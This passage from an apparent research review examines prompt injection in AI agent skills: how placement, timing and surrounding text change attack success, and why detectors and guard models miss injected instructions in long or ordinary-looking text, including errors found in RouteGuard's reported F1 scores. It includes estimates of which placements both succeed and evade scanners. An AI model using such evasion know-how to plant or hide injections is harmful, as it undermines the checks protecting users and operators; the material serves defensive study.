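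The comparison with the user's task is also uneven. Schmotz and colleagues tried four versions of the task, found no significant difference in success rates, and left the results out. For position, the paper reports only the share that succeeded at least once across the five lines, so readers can't compare the success rates at each line. Trying four versions of the task would probably have increased that share too, for the same reason that trying five lines did.

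The repeated-attempt test reported earlier varied the skill, the line and the task together. This should help an attacker at least as much as moving the line alone, but it produced fewer successes against four of the eight models. Against GPT-5.2, for instance, the success rate fell from 38.9% to 27.8%. Schmotz and colleagues warn that the two tests used different sets of injections and different judging models. Those differences seem large enough to hide a moderate effect of position or create the appearance of one.

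### One model with opposite preferences

Later text isn't always more influential. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, studied shopping assistants that recommend products in three stages. A search engine finds ten candidates, a language model called a reranker sorts them by relevance, and a second language model call, the generator, recommends three. A dishonest seller adds text to a product's listing to make the assistant recommend that product. Success here means a better place in a list and doesn't involve a harmful action.

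To isolate the effect of position, the researchers gave the same ten products to the reranker and, separately, to the generator. They then moved the attacked product between sixth and tenth place by swapping it with the product already there. Both stages used the same model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often, in percent, the attacked product made the top three for four of the seven attacks. It covers only products that were originally in sixth place.

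| Type of added text | Reranker, sixth | Reranker, tenth | Generator, sixth | Generator, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command to override the task | 49.2 | 83.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Text in the style of a review | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 50.8 |
| Instructions refined by another model | 48.0 | 76.8 | 82.2 | 71.2 |
| String optimised with the model's weights | 3.2 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 5.8 |

In all 14 comparisons, covering seven attacks and two groups of products, the generator favoured the attacked product more when it came earlier. The reranker favoured it more when it came later in 13 of the comparisons, and position made no difference in the other one. Since the model and the products were the same, the effect of position must depend on the job the model was given or on how the request was written.

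The last row suggests that some of the effect of position is unrelated to prompt injection. The optimised strings hardly worked, yet the generator still chose the product about twice as often from sixth place as from tenth. It probably favours any product that comes earlier, attacked or not. Yin and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that language models tend to recommend the first items in a list. A study that moves an injection around can therefore measure the model's general bias towards certain positions as well as its tendency to obey the injection.

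The experiment used one small model and two places, both in the lower half of the list, so it can't show what happens at the very top. It also moved whole documents, while Guo and colleagues moved a message within a document. The results don't contradict each other, but together they are evidence against a general rule that the last text has the most influence.

### Early or late in the task

An agent reads its sources one after another, so injections can also differ in when the agent reads them. Mou and colleagues compared injections at the earliest point where the agent would read outside text, at the second earliest, and at a random point. Earlier injections consistently succeeded more often. The researchers recommend stricter checks on what the agent reads in its first steps.

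Guo and colleagues found that the place of an instruction had almost no effect on whether the agent obeyed it. They took one workflow task in which the agent has to consult Slack, GitHub, Confluence and Jira, and wrote 24 versions of the request, one for each possible order of the four services. They tested each version with four places for the injection, five harmful goals and three positions within the text, for a total of 1,440 runs on GPT-5.4.

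| When the agent read the injected app | Conditional ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

The rate was highest when the agent read the injected app first, but it didn't fall steadily after that, and the intervals overlap. Guo and colleagues conclude that the surface matters more than the order. In the same runs, the rate was 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira. The intervals for the first three also overlap, so the greater variation between surfaces comes mainly from Jira.

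The two studies have complementary strengths. Guo and colleagues put every app in every position equally often, so differences between apps don't distort their comparison of early and late injections. In ToolHazard, the earliest place where an attacker can write is a different field from the second earliest, and it may be more effective for reasons unrelated to timing. But Mou and colleagues tested timing with a style of message that worked well on most of their models, including 59.1% of the time on GPT-5 in their main results. Guo and colleagues used a single task, and their injections succeeded only about 5% of the time on average. At that level, even if the true success rates were 7% for early injections and 3.5% for later ones, the difference would be hard to tell from chance.

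The way of counting can also produce an effect of timing. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the injection goes into the result of the agent's *d*-th tool call, and the success rate at depth *d* is

ASR(*d*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ **1**[*τ* ∈ args(*a*\*)]

The sum runs over the set *S* of 20 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the attacker's target text *τ* appears in the arguments of any action *a*\* the agent takes, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A run that ends before the *d*-th call counts as a failed attack even though the agent never read the injection, so the success rate could fall with depth even if the agent were just as likely to obey an injection at every depth.

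ToolHazard is less exposed to this problem, because Mou and colleagues placed injections only at points the agent had reached in a run without an attack. The agent may still take a different route once an attack is in place. Early injections also give the agent more steps to carry out the extra task.

Timing might also explain part of the README effect. The coding requests told the agent to look over the project's documentation before starting, so it probably read the README and TODO before many of the code and data files. The 24 orders covered only a workflow task, so they don't rule this out. If early text has more influence, as in ToolHazard, some of the difference between 86% and 30% could come from when GPT-5.4 read the instruction rather than the kind of file it was in. Running the coding tasks with the README read last would show how much.

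## Does placement within a skill change whether a detector catches the attack?

Scanners catch harmful code in a skill more often than harmful instructions in its text, and they rarely catch instructions in its images. It is less clear whether the position of a sentence within SKILL.md also matters. Most of the evidence on that comes from RouteGuard, a detector whose published results contain errors.

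### Code, text and images

*MalSkillBench* compares scanners on 3,944 malicious skills. In its code attacks, the harmful part is in a script or in a code block in SKILL.md. In its text attacks, all scripts are harmless and the harmful part is in the written instructions. A mixed attack needs both code and instructions to work. For example, the instructions may tell the agent to prepare a file that a script then uses. The table shows the recall, in percent, of four scanner configurations.

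| Scanner | Code | Text | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 99.8 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2 | 74.8 | 99.1 |
| Cisco, rules and language model | 96.5 | 83.1 | 98.9 |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9 | 18.7 | 72.0 |

Sentry's scanner, the strongest detector, caught 97.6% of text attacks, so the detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest detector "collapses" on them. It also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills, or 23%. The other three configurations lost recall on text attacks, and the rules-only scanner lost the most because its rules look for commands and known phrases.

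The code and text attacks differ in aim as well as placement. Of the 1,300 text attacks that the researchers generated, 940 are meant to change the agent's role, rules or answers, while none of the code attacks are. Some of these aims are inherently hard to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of the attacks that put biased or false content into the agent's output. Comparing code and text attacks that share an aim, such as stealing passwords, would separate the effect of placement from the effect of the aim.

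*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* has more direct evidence that scanners sometimes find an attack and then discount it because of where it is. Its researchers read the scanners' reports to find out why they had missed attacks. Skill-vetter, a scanner that uses a language model, missed 177 attacks in tests with three models. In 92 of these, it recognised the harmful instruction but passed the skill because the folder contained no code to carry it out. AI-Infra-Guard made the same mistake in 90 of its 412 misses. It also once dismissed its own injection warning on the grounds that SKILL.md contains trusted instructions.

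A scanner can't find an attack in a file it doesn't examine. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put harmful instructions in the teaching images of skills and kept explicit malicious instructions out of the text. Five public scanners with default settings flagged at most four of the 36 altered skills (11.1%). Most of the alerts concerned material already in the clean versions, so the scanners may have detected even fewer of the attacks.

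### How RouteGuard works

In *RouteGuard*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect injections from a language model's internal calculations as it reads a skill. They reasoned that an injected instruction can look like ordinary guidance, but must change those calculations if it works. RouteGuard doesn't retrain the model, but it needs access to the calculations, so they used two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B.

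RouteGuard examines only SKILL.md and never runs the skill. It first splits the file into sections. The header is one section, each heading in the body starts another, and RouteGuard divides very long sections into groups of paragraphs.

The model then reads the system prompt, the user's request, the skill and one of several short probes. The probes cover a general answer, whether to use the skill, a plan for using it safely, and the limits on what to execute. Each probe requires one pass through the model.

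During each pass, RouteGuard measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it processes the next. A model calculates attention many times over, in successive layers. For each layer, RouteGuard adds up the attention that the response gives to each section of the skill and computes an attention score:

AHS = *z*(*U*) + *z*(*M*) − *z*(*E*)

*U* is the attention that the most-attended section receives, and *M* is its lead over the next section. *E* is the entropy, which measures how evenly the attention is spread (1 is perfectly even). The function *z* puts the three on a common scale by converting each to standard deviations above or below its average. The score is high when one section receives much more attention than the rest.

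Suppose a presentation skill has three sections: a header, steps for editing slides, and design advice. An attacker adds a sentence to the description in the header. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Original skill | Altered skill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the header | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Attention to the editing steps | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Attention to the design advice | 0.16 | 0.12 |
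| *U* (highest) | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| *M* (lead over the next) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| *E* (evenness) | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| AHS | −1.4 | 1.2 |

The rest of the attention goes to text outside the skill. The example assumes averages of 0.25, 0.08 and 0.95 for *U*, *M* and *E*, with standard deviations of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. The altered skill therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 − (−0.2) = 1.2. The added sentence raised the score by 2.6. Xiao and colleagues use this difference between two versions of the same skill to compare placements. RouteGuard itself has no clean version to compare with. It combines the scores from many layers and all the probes into a single attention risk, *s*ₐ, between 0 and 1.

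A second calculation uses hidden states, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally. For each section *j*, RouteGuard computes

*g*ⱼ = cos(*r*, *u*ⱼ) − cos(*r*, *t*)

where *r* represents the response, *u*ⱼ the section, and *t* the trusted text from the system and the user. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. A high *g*ⱼ means that the response resembles the section more than it resembles what the user asked for. RouteGuard again looks for one section that stands out and derives a hidden-state risk, *s*ₕ.

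The final score is a weighted average:

*S* = *α* *s*ₐ + (1 − *α*) *s*ₕ

The weight *α* shifts *S* toward whichever risk was more reliable in earlier validation, is more consistent across the probes, shows a stronger signal, and is further from an undecided 0.5. For example, if *s*ₐ is 0.8, *s*ₕ is 0.5 and the two risks are otherwise equal, *α* is 0.69 and *S* is 0.71. RouteGuard flags the skill if *S* reaches a set threshold.

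### How placement shifts attention

Xiao and colleagues derived two sets of tests from SKILL-INJECT. The by-line test varies which line of SKILL.md contains the injection. The channel test compares injections in the description with direct edits to a line of the skill. The table shows the average increase in the attention score and the paper's margins.

| Placement | Increase in attention score |
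|---|---|
| Earliest fifth of lines | 0.58 ± 0.32 |
| Latest fifth of lines | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Description | 1.31 ± 0.36 |
| Direct line edit | 0.03 ± 0.09 |

The evidence for an effect of line position is weak. The correlation between position and the increase is −0.13, so a linear fit on position would explain about 2% of the variation. If the margins are standard errors, the gap between the earliest and latest lines is about 1.4 times its standard error, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

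The difference between descriptions and direct line edits is much larger than the margins. Part of it may arise because RouteGuard treats the short header as its own section, so a sentence added there makes up more of its section than it would in a long body section. The increase for direct line edits in the channel test is also smaller than the increase for even the latest lines in the by-line test, so the size of the effect must depend on more than position.

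Xiao and colleagues call the effect "attention hijacking", which is a strong term for the small changes they measured. On average, the share of attention going to the malicious text rose by 0.14 percentage points, and the share going to trusted text fell by 0.13 points. The scores look larger because they measure changes relative to the usual variation.

The injected text usually isn't what the model attends to most, either. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) split skills from SKILL-INJECT into headings, paragraphs, list items and similar passages, about 73 per skill, and ranked them by the attention each drew from a very small model. In 21 malicious test skills, the injected passage ranked first only 19% of the time but in the top ten 95% of the time. Random selection would put it in the top ten about 14% of the time, so attention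 is informative, but many ordinary instructions attract just as much of it. A keyword search ranked the injected passage first more often, in 48% of the skills, but missed it entirely in 14%.

Any detector that treats strong attention to an instruction as suspicious risks flagging harmless skills. Attention Tracker, which was built for injections in ordinary data, flagged all 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench*. Etteib and colleagues measured its AUROC on real marketplace skills at 0.564, barely better than guessing. RouteGuard's measure is more specific, but a harmless skill might also score high if one of its sections is exactly what the user needs.

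### Detection rates in the two tests

A larger shift in attention may not raise the detection rate, because the detector must also distinguish the shift from normal variation between skills. The next table gives recall in percent for RouteGuard and three detectors that analyse a skill's content: MalSkills, SkillProbe and Agent Skills in the Wild. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt several of the rival detectors from published descriptions, so the originals might perform differently.

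| Detector | By-line test | Channel test |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 73.3 | 6.1 |
| SkillProbe | 69.8 | 27.4 |
| Agent Skills in the Wild | 62.2 | 34.7 |
| RouteGuard | 71.6 | 64.4 |

All three competing detectors did far worse on the channel test, while RouteGuard lost only about seven points. Four other detectors caught under 30% of the attacks in both tests. A simple screen for suspicious words missed 95% of the attacks in the channel test and 79% in BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in ordinary outside content. Harmless skills contain more than three times as many instruction words per 100 tokens as the harmless material in BIPIA, which makes attacks harder to distinguish by their words.

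These results suggest that text-based detectors have particular trouble with descriptions, but don't prove it. The channel test's recall figures combine descriptions with direct line edits. The by-line test also uses different cases rather than the same injections in another place.

Another figure is weak evidence that detection differs between the two placements. According to the abstract, RouteGuard caught 90.51% of the description attacks that the word-based screen had missed. If every attack in the channel test were in a description, RouteGuard's recall would have to be at least 86% (0.9535 × 0.9051), not 64%. If half the attacks were line edits, both figures could be right, but RouteGuard would then have caught only about 40% of the line edits. That would be a large effect of placement, but the estimate rests on a guess about the mix of cases and on numbers that have other problems.

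### Errors in RouteGuard's results

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In the channel test, RouteGuard's precision is 0.9334 and its recall is 0.6442, which gives an F1 of 0.7623, but the paper reports 0.8834. The reported F1 differs from the formula's result in all the tests on skills.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Stated F1 | Calculated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
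| All of SKILL-INJECT | 0.8019 | 0.4218 | 0.7528 | 0.5528 |
| By-line test | 0.6077 | 0.7156 | 0.7945 | 0.6573 |
| Channel test | 0.9334 | 0.6442 | 0.8834 | 0.7623 |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 0.6393 | 0.5750 | 0.7867 | 0.6054 |
| Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild | 0.6393 | 0.5750 | 0.7427 | 0.6054 |
| BIPIA (no skills) | 0.7501 | 0.9944 | 0.8537 | 0.8551 |

Averaging doesn't explain the difference. Researchers often compute F1 for each run and then average the results, but that average can't be higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall. For example, if precision is 0.9 in two runs and recall is 0.3 in one and 0.9 in the other, the F1 scores are 0.45 and 0.90. Their average is 0.675, while the average precision and recall give an F1 of 0.72. All the other detectors' scores fit this pattern except those of RENNERVATE, an earlier attention-based detector, whose stated F1 is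 also too high.

Some researchers average the F1 for malicious items with the F1 for harmless ones, but this probably doesn't explain the 0.8834 in the channel test. A simple average could reach that figure only if the F1 for harmless skills were above 1, which is impossible. An average weighted by the number of skills would need nearly three harmless skills for every malicious one, but Xiao and colleagues describe SKILL-INJECT as paired harmless and poisoned files. The figures for the other detectors in the same table don't use such an average either.

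The two collections of real skills are supposed to be separate, yet all eight detectors have the same precision and recall on both, to four decimal places. Only RouteGuard's F1 differs. Most likely, the paper reports one set of results twice, in which case it has evidence from only one collection of real skills.

The F1 scores may be correct and other figures wrong. At a precision of 0.9334, an F1 of 0.8834 requires a recall of about 84%, which fits the 90.51% figure for description attacks better than the stated 64% does. The paper describes a revised detector and revised experiments, so some figures may come from an older version. Readers can't tell which ones without the individual predictions.

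The answer affects two of the paper's main claims. Xiao and colleagues say that combining attention with hidden states works much better than using either alone. If the precision and recall are right, the combination scores 0.7623 in the channel test and attention alone scores 0.7637, so combining them gains nothing there. In the by-line test, MalSkills has higher precision than RouteGuard (0.7889) and higher recall, so its F1 should also be higher, but the paper ranks RouteGuard first.

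Xiao and colleagues also conclude that reliable defence requires internal signals, not just the text. This remains an open question. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* offers weak evidence that the text can be enough. It reports F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.93 on SKILL-INJECT for four scanners that have the model Qwen3.6 read the text. But the test set had 100 malicious skills and only 20 harmless ones, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 0.91, and only two of the four clearly did better.

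### Alerts on clean skills

If a scanner raises the same alert on the clean version of a skill, its alert on the poisoned version doesn't show that it noticed the attack. According to the June 2026 abstract of POISE, the attack on GPT-5.2 mentioned earlier, scanners that use language models flagged 74.6% of clean skills on average, and only 5.6% of the poisoned variants gained a new high-risk alert. Hao and colleagues rewrote the paper in October around a different attack, and the new abstract omits these figures.

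The 5.6% may understate how well the scanners performed. If an alert counts as new only when the clean skill had none, about three-quarters of the variants could not gain one. The scanners would then have detected roughly 22% of the attacks they could have detected (5.6 out of 25.4), which is still poor.

Ordinary recall figures don't reveal this problem, because a scanner that flags the clean version of a skill gets credit for catching the attack wherever the attacker puts it. This false credit probably doesn't explain the difference in recall between code and text attacks in *MalSkillBench*. The paper uses randomly chosen harmless skills as cover for every kind of attack, so alerts on the cover material should raise recall for code and text by similar amounts. To compare positions within SKILL.md, where the differences may be small, researchers need to scan each skill with and without the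 injection.

### Why the most obeyed place may not be the best hidden

Detection depends on which files the scanner examines and how unusual an instruction looks among the surrounding text. Whether the agent obeys the instruction depends on the model doing the task, so an instruction can be most effective in a place where it is also easy to find.

For example, scripts made the context-dependent attacks in SKILL-INJECT more successful, but scanners are better at finding attacks in code. The table shows the estimated percentage of attacks that would both escape each scanner and succeed. Each estimate is the SKILL-INJECT success rate, repeated in the first row, multiplied by the share of attacks the scanner missed in *MalSkillBench*.

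| Scanner | Through a script | In text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 53.8 |
| Cisco, rules only | 38 | 44 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.6 | 14 |

An attack is more dangerous in the script when no scanner is used, but more dangerous in the text when either scanner is used. These estimates are rough because the two benchmarks contain different attacks, and the calculation assumes that the attacks a scanner misses succeed as often as the ones it catches would.

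A person might notice a strange sentence in a skill's description that a word-based screen would miss, because descriptions are short and marketplaces display them to people who are choosing a skill. Few of those people will read the whole body. The June abstract of POISE also describes injections in the header as easy to inspect. Its figures imply that GPT-5.2 carried out header injections in 86.7% of trials and injections at a random place in the body in 61.3%, counting only trials in which the agent also completed the user's task.

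If attention to an injection and obedience to it rise together, detectors that measure attention should do best against the most successful attacks. Xiao and colleagues divided attacks into five groups by how much the attention score rose. From the smallest increase to the largest, the groups' success rates were 25%, 42%, 67%, 58% and 100%. Success clearly tended to rise with attention, but the rates are consistent with groups of only 12 cases each. Etteib and colleagues assume that a model would never follow an injection that fails to attract its attention. Taken strictly, that assumption conflicts with the lowest group, where a quarter of attacks succeeded with little change in the score. The detector's model may also differ from the agent's. A company whose agent runs on a closed model would have to measure attention in an open one and assume that both respond to the skill in the same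 way.

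## Why do detectors miss instructions in long or ordinary-looking text?

A detector can miss an injected instruction for at least four reasons. It may never receive the passage, or it may receive a long text but give too little weight to the middle. Harmless text around the instruction may lower the score, or the wording may look harmless even on its own. A detector could miss the backup line in the presentation skill for any of these reasons, since the line sits deep in a skill of about 253,000 characters, the text around it is real advice about slides, and the instruction is only to make a backup. Splitting a long file into short pieces helps when length is the problem, but it doesn't help when the wording looks harmless, and it produces more false alarms.

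### Text the detector never receives

Many detectors accept only a limited amount of text. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small classifiers with a window of 512 tokens: ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. A program that uses these classifiers has to split or truncate longer text. The recommended maximum for a skill's body is 5,000 tokens, about ten times the window. At four characters per token, the presentation skill has about 63,000 tokens, so a classifier given only the first 512 would process less than 1% of it.

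Text that exceeds the detector's window is the easiest cause to rule out, because an operator can compare the text's length with the window. Biswas did so for 250 documents with injected instructions. The longest had 206 tokens and fit in the window, so the misses in that study have other causes. The median length was only 19 tokens, though, which is very short for a document with an added instruction, so the results describe short texts.

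*Prompt Overflow* concerns a related mismatch, in which a guard and the main model see different parts of an input.

### How recall falls with length

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tests how guards cope with long texts. It surrounds each of a set of harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety benchmarks with Wikipedia text, producing inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. The paper's labels for these lengths, 0.25k to 32k, are in words, and the longest inputs have roughly 44,000 tokens.

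The guards in this experiment look for harmful content, such as requests for help with a crime, not prompt injections. The results show how such models respond to length and position, but the recall figures don't apply to injections in skills.

The table gives recall in percent for seven of the guards. The average covers all 13 models and uses the strict mode for the two that also have a loose one.

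| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 32.4 |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2 | 59.8 | 23.6 | 19.8 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
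| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of 13 models | 76.0 | 63.7 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 25.1 |

Average recall had already fallen to 44.9% at 4,096 words, which is close to the recommended maximum for a skill's body. Three of the guards recovered slightly at the greatest lengths, one by eight points, although Chen and colleagues write that recall fell steadily for all of them.

As the text grew, most guards answered "safe" more often, while the share of harmless inputs they passed hardly changed on average. Some also failed to give usable answers. At 32,768 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's replies didn't follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues count every such reply as a mistake. Part of WildGuard's sharp decline is therefore a formatting failure, which an operator could handle by treating an unreadable reply as an alert.

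### The middle of a long text

Chen and colleagues placed each passage at the start of the input, at the end, or at one of three points in between. For prompts, average recall was 6.7 percentage points higher at the two edges than at the three middle points at 256 words, and 30.9 points higher at 16,384 words. For model responses, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points.

The gap shrank again when the length doubled to 32,768 words, but only because the guards' recall for harmful text at the end of a prompt fell from 55.5% to 31.3%. In responses, recall was highest at the start at every length, and the end had no clear advantage over the middle. Chen and colleagues link this to the chat template, the fixed layout in which a guard receives a conversation. In their account, guards check for signs of harm at both ends of a prompt but mainly at the start of a response.

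The guards differed greatly at 8,192 and 16,384 words. NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard had gaps of 38 to 44 points between positions. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard caught most harmful passages regardless of position, though PolyGuard's recall dropped by another 24 points at the greatest length. WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly everything at every position.

A different pattern appears in work by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*. Most guards are autoregressive, which means that they process the text from left to right and then predict a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues built a guard called LLaDA-Guard on a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text *x* and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the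 text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe:

*s* = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe)

It flags the text if *s* is above zero. The verdict depends on how well each label explains the whole text, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence.

Lek and colleagues placed the decisive harmful phrase at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of meaningless filler. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 at every position, but several autoregressive guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt. Each guard's F1 is reported relative to its own best, so the results show sensitivity to position but not which guard detects harm best.

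In *LongGuard*, by contrast, the start was one of the best positions. Several guards, including WildGuard, appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The studies also used different filler, and F1 counts false alarms while recall doesn't. The position where a guard performs worst may well depend on such details, so a company would have to test its own guard on its own kind of text.

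The experiment also doesn't prove that diffusion made LLaDA-Guard steadier, because the guards differ in their training data too. Lek and colleagues tested a version that has the same weights but predicts the verdict directly. Its average F1 on five standard benchmarks was 79.2, compared with 83.3 for the full method, but they didn't report the same comparison for position. The full method needs more computation because, by default, it restores the text three times under each of two labels, which takes six passes per verdict.

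### Harmless text around the instruction

Padding a harmful passage with harmless text makes the input longer and also lowers the share of it that is harmful. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues padded some inputs with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, recall fell by 18 points (from 85.4% to 67.5%) with harmful padding and by 51 points with Wikipedia text. They conclude that dilution by harmless text is the main cause of the drop and length a lesser one.

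That control also removes the effect of position, because it places copies at the start, middle and end. The 33-point difference therefore includes the effects of both dilution and the guards' weakness in the middle of a text. Chen and colleagues mention the models' context limits as one possible reason for the remaining 18 points, so some of that loss may come from passages the detector never receives.

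In six of the guards, the share of attention on the harmful passage just before the verdict was three to five times smaller in the longest inputs than in the shortest. The margin, which is the guard's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", also shrank in all six. In several, it often fell below zero, which turns the verdict to "safe". For example, if a guard scores "unsafe" at 6 and "safe" at 4, the margin is 2 and the guard flags the text. If added Wikipedia text changes the scores to 4.5 and 5, the margin is −0.5 and the guard lets the same passage through.

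Across 48 combinations of guard and length, attention, margin and recall rose and fell together even after the researchers controlled for length (partial correlations of 0.56 to 0.83). This is consistent with a causal chain from diluted attention to missed attacks, but correlations can't establish one, so the researchers also tested what happened when they hid parts of the input. When they hid everything except the harmful passage, recall on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the passage and left an equal amount of Wikipedia text visible, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the inputs.

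Chen and colleagues use the second result to show that shortening the text isn't enough. It also suggests that the guards flagged some of the original 47.8% for reasons other than the harmful text, since they flagged nearly a quarter of these inputs when the text they were given contained nothing harmful.

The top 5% of attention heads, the units within each layer of a model that calculate attention in parallel, supplied 28% to 52% of the attention to the harmful passage. Multiplying selected heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had no benefit. The selected heads seem to help the guard find the passage, but strengthening them recovered much less recall than removing the filler did.

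Recall also depends on the type of filler. It was about two to four points higher when the Wikipedia text was on a topic related to the harmful passage. In a smaller test with six guards, recall fell from 83.7% to 49.0% when the filler was program code and from 68.7% to 27.3% when it was ordinary conversation. The loss therefore isn't limited to encyclopedia articles and also occurs with code, which skills often contain.

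Biswas found that even a short passage of coherent text can hide an instruction from a detector. Biswas surrounded mildly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either a harmless document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions in the document an average score of 0.007 and those in the padding 0.600, on a scale where 1 means a certain attack. Length was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero throughout.

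This doesn't contradict the finding that longer texts cause more misses, since 600 characters is only about 100 words, which is shorter than the shortest inputs in *LongGuard*. Both effects might make detectors miss an instruction in a long skill, because the skill surrounds it with a lot of coherent and mostly useful text.

### Instructions that look harmless anywhere

Biswas gave the three classifiers two kinds of instruction, each alone and inside a document, to separate the effect of wording from that of the surrounding text. One kind was openly harmful, and the other was mildly worded but still took over the model's task, as an unwanted order to translate the answer would. The table shows the average scores.

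| Detector | Mild, alone | Mild, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

All three detectors scored mild instructions close to zero when they were inside a document, but for different reasons. The larger Prompt Guard 2 also scored them near zero on their own, so the wording must be responsible. ProtectAI-v2 scored them 0.523 on their own, and the document lowered the score. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 scored them low on their own and even lower inside a document.

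Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the insertion of an instruction. This describes the larger Prompt Guard 2 well but fits ProtectAI-v2 less well, because ProtectAI-v2 scored mild instructions higher than harmful ones when the instructions stood alone.

A score near zero can still count as a detection if the detector's threshold is lower. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, which gave 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. The averages of 0.070 and 0.005 are above their thresholds, probably because a few high scores pull them up, so the miss rates are clearer. In a larger set of 150 instructions that took over the task from inside a document, ProtectAI-v2 missed 69%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 69% and the smaller one missed 97%. For 60 insertions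 that contained scams or misinformation, the rates were 65%, 22% and 90%. Openly harmful content made a large difference mainly for the larger Prompt Guard 2.

A better threshold would not have helped the detectors much. When Biswas set the thresholds so that only 1% of harmless documents raised an alarm, the detectors missed 96% to 100% of the instructions that took over the task. Their AUROC on that set was between 0.42 and 0.63, so their scores barely separated attacks from harmless documents.

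A general language model was better at telling the same attacks from harmless documents, so mild wording evidently doesn't hide an instruction from every type of detector. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each text contained an injection and used the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. At its threshold, the model missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.909, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more attacks with a moderate increase in false alarms.

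Relying on wording also makes detectors flag harmless text. Of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46%, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%.

Biswas ran the document attacks on two small Qwen models, and 41% to 43% of them worked. Attacks that the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught, though the numbers are too small to be certain.

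Defining an attack remains difficult in such tests. Biswas left out inserted instructions such as a request to recommend a book, because a detector may be right to let them pass. But an instruction to translate an answer can be just as legitimate if the user wants a translation.

### Nine detectors on long documents

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The tasks were reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing code and summarising emails. For each task, they used 100 documents generated with GPT-5 and a set of real ones. The injected text was written as a message from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser who wanted a high rating for the paper.

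The table shows the lowest and highest error rates of each detector across the eight sets of documents.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 33–100% |
| Attention Tracker | 17–53% | 0–50% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–100% | 0–5% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DistilBERT-based detector | 100% | 0–3% |
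| DeBERTa-based detector | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |

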